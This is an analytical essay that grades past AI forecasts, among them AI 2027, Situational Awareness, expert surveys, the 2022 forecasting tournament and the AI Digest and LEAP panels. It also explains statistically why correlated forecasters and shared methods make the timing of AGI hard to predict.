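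The group's biggest error in August was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It had used a single survey, which showed no increase, although the group felt that people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier. One commenter replied that people who work on AI are bound to get that impression, because they mostly meet others who care about it. The group agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over its impressions. It also accepted that this category probably shouldn't count towards the pace, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

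### Moving the dates

In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, a period that forecasters call takeoff. To adjust the dates, the group divides the time between the scenario's publication and each event by the pace multiplier. The publication date, April 2025, is 2025.25 in decimal years. Takeoff begins 1.75 years after publication, at the start of 2027, and ends 2.75 years after publication, at the end of 2027.

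At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the start of takeoff moves to 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.65, or 2027.9, and the end moves to 2025.25 + 2.75 ÷ 0.65, or 2029.5. Takeoff then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, a year and a half instead of one year.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
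| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The range the group gave in August therefore moves the start of takeoff by about seven months, from March to October 2027. Counting from the arrival of the scenario's superhuman coder, in March 2027 rather than January, makes each adjusted start about three months later.

Dividing by a single multiplier assumes that the later steps will be delayed in the same proportion as the early ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this because they expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow. When they allowed for that, takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This still put the start earlier than either of their medians at the time.

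Kokotajlo still gave the method little weight in August. A pace of 75 percent implied an Automated Coder by mid-2027, but he moved his forecast earlier by only one month in response. His caution seems reasonable, because the method uses early, easily measured steps to predict when later ones will happen, and the later ones may depend on different things.

### What a multiplier below 1 means

The forecasters had chosen a scenario faster than most of them expected, so a pace of 65 percent doesn't mean that they were too optimistic by a third. One co-author suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, with about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

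It is fairer to compare the grades with the pace that each forecaster's median implied. The scenario reaches TED-AI by the end of 2027, 2.75 years after publication. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. If that means the middle of the year, it is 3.25 years after publication, which implies about 0.85 of the scenario's pace (2.75 ÷ 3.25). Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 0.44. The February grade of 0.65 was therefore lower than Kokotajlo's median implied and higher than Lifland's, and the August range of 0.70 to 0.90 was close to what Kokotajlo had expected.

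Short delays can also matter more than they seem to. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found that the scenario's specific predictions for August had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". But August was only four months after the scenario was published. If something predicted to take four months takes five, progress is running at 0.8 times the predicted pace, and if that continued, takeoff would start about five months late. The check also used a newer version of one benchmark than the scenario did, and one of its best scores came from software that ran GPT-5 ten times on each task.

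### Events without numbers

Many of the scenario's claims aren't numerical. Lifland and Kokotajlo went through those for 2025 sentence by sentence and judged most to be on pace. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but struggled to attract many users, as the scenario predicted. Coding agents became much more successful, also as predicted, though people gave them instructions through workplace chat less often than the scenario suggested.

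Some of these successes count for very little. For example, AI 2027 describes companies training their models to follow a written specification of how to behave, which they were already doing when it came out. The group admitted that this was an easy prediction. A grade of "mostly on pace" would mean more if the group had said beforehand which predictions were hard.

Most of the clear misses concern competition and politics rather than technology. In the scenario, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the group thought the real lead was at most two months. In a section set in mid-2026, called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and gives priority to acquiring computing power. The group had seen no sign of this by August. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the scenario's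 leading company. The scenario's prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind was right, since one index put the gap at about seven.

These misses matter for the predicted date because the scenario's events depend on one another. A company with a lead of a few weeks has less room to slow down for safety than one with a lead of nine months, and a government that has taken over its AI industry can speed it up or stop it. The pace multiplier does not account for the size of a company's lead or for government control.

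### The surprise of November 2026

In November the speed-up, which had been the quantity furthest behind the scenario, moved ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report and calculated that this was five months ahead.

The scenario's own figure for the end of 2026, 1.9, covers software research alone. If computing power and software used to contribute equally to progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that software research is about 2.4 times as fast, which is higher than the scenario's figure.

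A five-month lead means that reality took about 19 months to reach a level that the scenario reaches after 24, or about 1.26 times the predicted pace. In February the group had estimated that AI's speed-up of research was progressing at only about 17 percent of the predicted pace. Such a large change in nine months must come partly from how the speed-up was measured. The February figure compared the group's own rough estimates with an outdated starting point, while the November figure came from METR's study of one company.

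The November figure may also be wrong. METR warned that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, and that factors other than AI probably explained more of the acceleration in late 2025. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24. If computing power and software again count equally, software research would be only about 1.5 times as fast, which is behind the scenario.

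If the estimate is roughly right, the AI Futures Model did badly. Less than three months earlier, it had given this result less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group.

The error is especially awkward because the group had already revised its estimate of this quantity. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027 with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later. A significant reason was that the new model predicted a smaller speedup in research from AI before it could automate all coding. On this point, the old model now looks more accurate than its more sophisticated replacement.

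The August update had also made the group more confident. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive gave almost the same date. But all three used the same model for everything else, including how AI affects the pace of research, so comparing them couldn't reveal a mistake there. The group had warned that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

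### How much trust should the model lose?

Events that a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance will sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that a model is wrong. How much the surprise should count against the model depends on what other models predicted and how reliable the measurement is.

Suppose a rival model gave such a speed-up a 30 percent chance, and someone trusted both models equally. If the speed-up is certainly real, that person should multiply their odds on the first model by 4/30, which lowers their trust in it from 50 to about 12 percent.

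METR's estimate isn't certain, however. Suppose that METR would report a speed-up of this size 80 percent of the time if it were real, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Under the first model, the probability of such a report is 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1, or about 13 percent. Under the rival, it is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1, or 31 percent. Trust in the first model now falls only to about 29 percent. Someone who still believed that model completely would conclude that the report was probably mistaken, with only a 25 percent chance that the speed-up was real (0.032 ÷ 0.128).

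The group mostly accepted the measurement and doubted its own model. Until the group finds the cause of the error, the model's exact dates deserve much less trust than they had in August. The model's general account of how AI speeds up research could still be right, since the error may come from one or two inputs.

Unknown mistakes in a model can make its predicted date too late as well as too early. In August, Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for such mistakes. He had done the same with the previous model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and if he is right about that, the old model's date will turn out to have been closer than his 2030 median.

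### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

At least three outsiders have graded Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Nathan Delisle checked its arithmetic after a year and found the predicted growth in effective compute "roughly supported". Jamie Harris reviewed the essay's wider claims in March 2026. A scorecard posted on the Effective Altruism Forum two years after the essay's publication has a verdict on each of eight main predictions.

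| Prediction | Evidence by mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | About 83% on a test of professional tasks | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Growth close to the predicted trend | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards trillions of dollars | Faster than predicted | On track |
| Open-source AI fades | Open models three to six months behind the best | Wrong |
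| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Strong coding, but no complete research without people | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | Growing involvement, but no project | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | – | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | – | Too early |

Verdicts such as "on track" are easier to read than multipliers, but they don't show how close each prediction came. Delisle found that individual models were up to half an order of magnitude (about a factor of three) above or below the predicted trend for effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, that is six months of progress, so a model judged "on track" can be up to six months ahead of the trend or behind it.

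Aschenbrenner's clearest wrong prediction was that open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run, would fade as the leading American companies kept their best methods secret. Instead, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models only a few months behind the best private ones, at a fraction of the price. This weakens one of his main policy arguments, that guarding the companies' secrets would give the United States a lasting advantage.

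A commenter objected that the best models were still private and that investors clearly thought they would stay ahead. The grader replied that being three to six months behind is the opposite of fading, but accepted that the claim about a lasting advantage was less settled. Under the scorecard's rules, the verdict returns to "open" if the gap grows beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Few graders say in advance what would change their minds, though doing so makes their later verdicts much easier to trust.

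Aschenbrenner's mistake about open-source AI has almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive. If anything, rapid progress at several companies suggests that the methods are easier to reproduce than he thought. The three predictions that are on track are more relevant to the date, but two of them are about the money and computing power going into AI rather than what AI can do.

The scorecard also shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. It put AI revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July 2026, within weeks of the scorecard. That closed the gap if Aschenbrenner's figure was for both companies combined, but not if it was for one.

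### When the early steps are right and the last one is wrong

An early success is evidence for a short timeline only if people with longer timelines thought it less likely. Suppose that someone who expects AGI in 2027 gave an 80 percent chance that companies would build the predicted amount of computing power, and a sceptic gave 70 percent. If the companies build it, the odds in favour of the first person's view rise by a factor of only 80/70, or about 1.14. Seven independent successes like this would multiply the odds by about 2.5, but seven that all result from the same building boom would provide little more evidence than one.

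The speed-up of AI research is a much better test. If the first person gave a large speed-up by the end of 2026 a 50 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 5 percent, seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the first person's view by ten. But the speed-up is one of the hardest quantities to measure, because the best evidence is inside the companies, whereas outsiders can easily count revenue and data centres.

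The time horizon shows how a quantity can be on schedule and then fall far behind. In February, METR's 80 percent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's model. But in that model the horizon grows at an accelerating rate, to about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the real horizon passed three hours in April. To reach 120 hours by the end of December, it would have had to double every month and a half from then on.

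In October, Todd's own forecast of about six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. Six hours is a twentieth of the model's figure, and at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take more than another year to reach that figure. An accelerating curve and a steady one can be almost identical at first, so nobody could tell from the good grade in February which curve AI was following.

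By late 2026, two of the most relevant measures therefore gave conflicting results, with the speed-up of research apparently ahead of the scenario and the time horizon far behind. METR may have overestimated the speed-up. AI may also be able to help researchers a great deal without being able to work reliably alone for weeks, in which case the model relied on the wrong measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already guessed in February that it would be hard to be very confident by the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

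A forecaster who was right about the early steps may also be wrong about the later ones, because different things determine them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions, including chatbots that reason in writing and then agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly decide what happens with AI, so forecasters who succeeded by extending technical trends will do less well.

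The misses in AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* fit this pattern, though Kokotajlo did foresee a political decision, the sweeping American controls on AI chip exports. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027, the accuracy of AI 2027's figures for 2025 will be of very little help in predicting when AGI arrives.

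## How accurate have groups of forecasters been?

A group of forecasters gives graders many more predictions to check than a single forecaster or scenario does. Sometimes AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so graders can compare them. Most forecasts of AGI have not come due, so graders mainly check forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark scores and company revenues.

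### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The oldest check covers human-level AI itself. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of these to a single year. Armstrong used the midpoint for ranges and the median answer for surveys.

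Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common, so many of these predictions must be wrong by decades, whenever AGI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular claims about how people choose their dates. One, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that point, about 17 percent would have fallen that close by chance, so there is little evidence for the law.

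The evidence better supports the claim that AI is always about twenty years away. Just over a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Such a date is convenient for researchers because it makes their work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their careers. It may also be what people honestly believed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years, but little evidence that a bias causes the cluster.

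Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had put AI about as many years away as the other predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the failed predictions couldn't include very distant dates. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away.

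Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, Kurzweil and Good each counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts, while Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article about Shakey, was among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions according to who had made them.

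| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table can't show which group was more accurate, since most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

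### The 2016 survey of researchers

In its first survey of AI researchers, in 2016, AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. A task counted as feasible in the survey if a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year, so Levermore graded the forecasts of what would be feasible within five and a half years and allowed the labs one more year to do each task.

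The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. He was fairly unsure of his count, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 15, because some tasks were hard to judge and labs may not have published everything they could do.

The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. The score would have been worse, at 0.26 or 0.27, if the researchers had predicted every task to be 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer, so they were about right on the overall pace. They were less accurate about particular fields. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

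Someone who expected nine of the tasks to become feasible, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28 percent chance and scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of which tasks were easier therefore improved their score by only 0.03, to 0.19. Levermore often rounded their probabilities down, though, so a more careful calculation might show a larger improvement.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT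 came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
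| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad result surprised participants most. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, a silver-medal score, and 35 in 2025, a gold-medal score. Each problem is worth seven points, so the difference was equivalent to one more solved problem.

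The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but not over the whole tournament. Overall, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

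In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about technology and lucky that AI progressed quickly. We can't tell which explanation is right from the four AI questions, because AI did better than expected on all of them.

Participants were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat the rule that assumed trends would continue.

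The tournament will produce more evidence in 2030, the deadline for its question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent, but only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom does say so, the odds favouring the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' will rise ninefold. If he doesn't, the odds favouring the superforecasters' forecast will rise by only about 9 percent (a ratio of 99 to 91).

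### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
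| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The group did well on four of the five, considering how much the scores rose during the year. Its near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards, so combining the two groups produced an accurate overall median.

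Some of the results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the test's seven problems. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't fully comparable.

Among the benchmark forecasts, those for Cybench, a hacking test, were the most clearly wrong. Some respondents wrongly expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others seem not to have looked at how quickly scores were already rising.

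The group made a larger error on revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of about 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains about 40 percent of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually by a factor of about 4.8.

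Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the score from answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, but the group was clearly less accurate here than on benchmarks.

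The group overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That fits the results, though revenue fits less well, since forecasters had figures for it and still missed by nearly half.

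### The LEAP panel and Todd's comparison

Members of the LEAP panel, who began forecasting in 2025, underestimated AI by more than the AI Digest group had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon enough after the survey closed for the institute to note it in the results.

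Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he published a comparison of several groups' forecasts. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% before 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | All groups: 3–3.5 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
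| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

All five forecasts were too low. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's, so most of the panel was off by more. The AI Digest group had predicted a higher score for a date one year earlier.

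The time-horizon forecasts suggest how so many people could make the same mistake. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question in April 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, or about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original estimate, but horizons had been doubling in less than five months during 2025. The panel may have extended the right trend at an outdated rate. METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, so the forecast was out of date before the survey closed.

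Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders, in his view, were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that people would have done well to assume that anything the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's rule is much less useful for AGI. It allows for the actual time to be anywhere from one to three times the forecast, so a forecast of two to three years becomes two to nine. For Hassabis's October 2026 statement, the range is late 2028 to late 2035, which includes most of the dates that people on either side of the debate consider likely.

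The comparison also depends on which of the leaders' many statements Todd chose. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly concluded that company leaders had been among the most accurate about recent progress and would probably be only a few years too early. But the two judgments aren't independent, because 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, also published Todd's 2025 article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

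Although forecasters underestimated some things, most were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed with them, and thinks only one of his forecasts, for revenue, may prove too optimistic.

### A famous unsolved problem

The largest known error concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, on 8 September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the company used as many as 10,000 AI agents at once and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis,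 another prize problem. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, though they thought its age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close.

Other forecasters did only slightly better. Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. He thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such rapid progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

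The researchers' median was 28 years too late, but they may still have thought a solution by 2026 was possible. If forecasters considered a solution equally likely in every year, the researchers' median of 30 years implies about a 4 percent chance by September 2026, and the LEAP forecast implies about 7 percent. The result surprised both groups, but it changes the odds that one group's forecast was better than the other's by a factor of less than two.

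Some simple extrapolations did better. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that since computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that mathematicians took this forecast as a joke because it rested on two data points, and that it now looks conservative. The example doesn't show that two data points are enough, because people have made many such extrapolations and tend to repeat the ones that came true.

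### Why 400 forecasters are not 400 trials

If the errors of 421 forecasters were independent, guesses that were too high would cancel out guesses that were too low. The typical error of the average forecast would then be about a twentieth of one person's, since the square root of 421 is about 20.

Forecasters' errors aren't independent, though, because they follow the same news. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A group of N people is then worth only this many independent forecasters:

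N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.25, a group of 421 forecasters is equivalent to about four independent ones. Adding a thousand more people makes almost no difference, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is four. If ρ is only 0.1, the 421 are equivalent to about ten independent forecasters.

The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey show how strong this effect can be. Respondents could give an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result, and 111 people gave a valid one for revenue. If each had been well calibrated and their errors had been independent, about 22 intervals would have missed, and there would almost never have been more than 35 misses. There were 47. Many respondents had started from the same outdated figure and assumed similar growth.

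| Question | Valid 80% intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

About 77 percent of all 906 intervals contained the result, close to the 80 percent expected from perfect calibration. But the intervals concern only seven events, and the average depends heavily on which events the survey asked about. With more questions about business and fewer about benchmarks, the same people might have looked badly overconfident. Only a little over a third of those who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

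Forecasts of different events can share errors too. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI results a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If that made all four likely, they are closer to a single result, and the evidence favours the experts by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1.

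The problem is even worse for AGI. The combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a date of 2047, but AGI's arrival will provide only one test of one widely shared view. Surveying ten times as many people would not provide more tests.

### Who chooses to forecast

The people who answer a survey also differ from those who don't. AI Digest recruited most of its respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. The median forecasts therefore reflect the views of a fairly young group worried about AI, and people recruited through a different newsletter could have given different forecasts.

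Experts are also self-selected. People who think human-level AI is possible soon have more reason to study AI, and even more reason to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this probably leads researchers to predict human-level AI decades too early. The argument relies partly on the large gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, which also appears in Armstrong's revised figures.

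People who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, so someone who expects AI in two hundred years may see no reason to say so. AI Impacts thinks this makes the median published prediction less than a decade earlier than it would otherwise be.

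A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie illustrates the effect. Most public predictions from before 1980 proved too early. Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made such predictions, and most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's collection appears to count the whole survey as one of its 95 predictions.

These biases explain why groups give different dates, but not which group is right. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated the effect of optimism and treated it as a source of error. Since then, the more optimistic groups have usually been more accurate about AI benchmarks and revenue, while optimists about climate technology have been less accurate. A reader who added twenty years to every AI researcher's forecast to correct for optimism would have made many of them less accurate.

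Superforecasters may have their own bias, toward predicting that little will change by the deadline. That is often the safest forecast for the political questions on which they built their reputations, and they may rely on the same habit when they forecast a technology that is changing quickly. This would explain why they did worse than experts on AI but better on climate technology, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

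### What benchmark accuracy implies about the date of AGI

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents to the AI Digest survey had a median date of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on benchmark scores. Inferring from this that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030 is the kind of reasoning the AI Futures Project calls naive.

Epoch AI compared the accuracy of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with that of respondents who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, where higher scores are better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39 percent of the time.

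The groups scored about equally even though their forecasts differed. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. Suppose they expected 45 percent on that test and the others expected 35 percent, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score, 40.7 percent, would be only about 1.03 times as likely on the first view as on the second, so someone undecided between the two views would have almost no reason to favor either.

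Better benchmark forecasts might not resolve disagreements about when HLMI will arrive either. Someone who doubts, as Erdil does, that test scores are a good guide to real jobs can expect HLMI decades later than someone who predicts the same scores, even if all those predictions are correct.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Those long-term forecasts were about catastrophes rather than when AGI will arrive, but in both cases short-term accuracy gave little help in choosing between long-term views. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's calibration properly.

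Revenue might distinguish the two groups better, since it depends on whether customers find AI useful. The median revenue forecast was far too low, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that AI may be becoming useful faster than either group expected. But its published comparison of the two groups covers only the benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether people with early dates did any better on revenue. Both groups predicted the benchmark scores well, which is as much reason to trust the people who expect HLMI later as the supporters of the 2030 date.

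## Why is the progress of a single project hard to predict?

The AI Digest respondents were predicting the best score from any company, which is easier than predicting what one company will achieve. If a company chooses a poor method or cancels a model, a rival may still set the next record. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that OpenAI shelved an update to Astra in September 2026 because it did a little worse on a few of the company's evaluations. A setback like this hardly shows in a trend that follows the best model from any developer.

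### Ten projects with a 20 percent chance each

Suppose ten companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of building AGI by 2030. The probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An observer could therefore be confident that AGI will arrive by 2030, even though the leaders of each company should expect their own project to fail.

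Real projects aren't independent, because companies use similar methods, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff. Suppose the method they all use has only an even chance of being able to produce AGI by 2030. If it can, each company has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and if it can't, they all fail. Each company's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50 percent.

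| What the projects share | Correlation between any two | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 89% |
| Funding: 30% chance each in good times, 10% in bad times, both equally likely | 0.06 | 81% |
| A method with a 50% chance of working, and 40% each if it does | 0.25 | 50% |
| A method with a 25% chance of working, and 80% each if it does | 0.75 | 25% |
| Everything | 1 | 20% |

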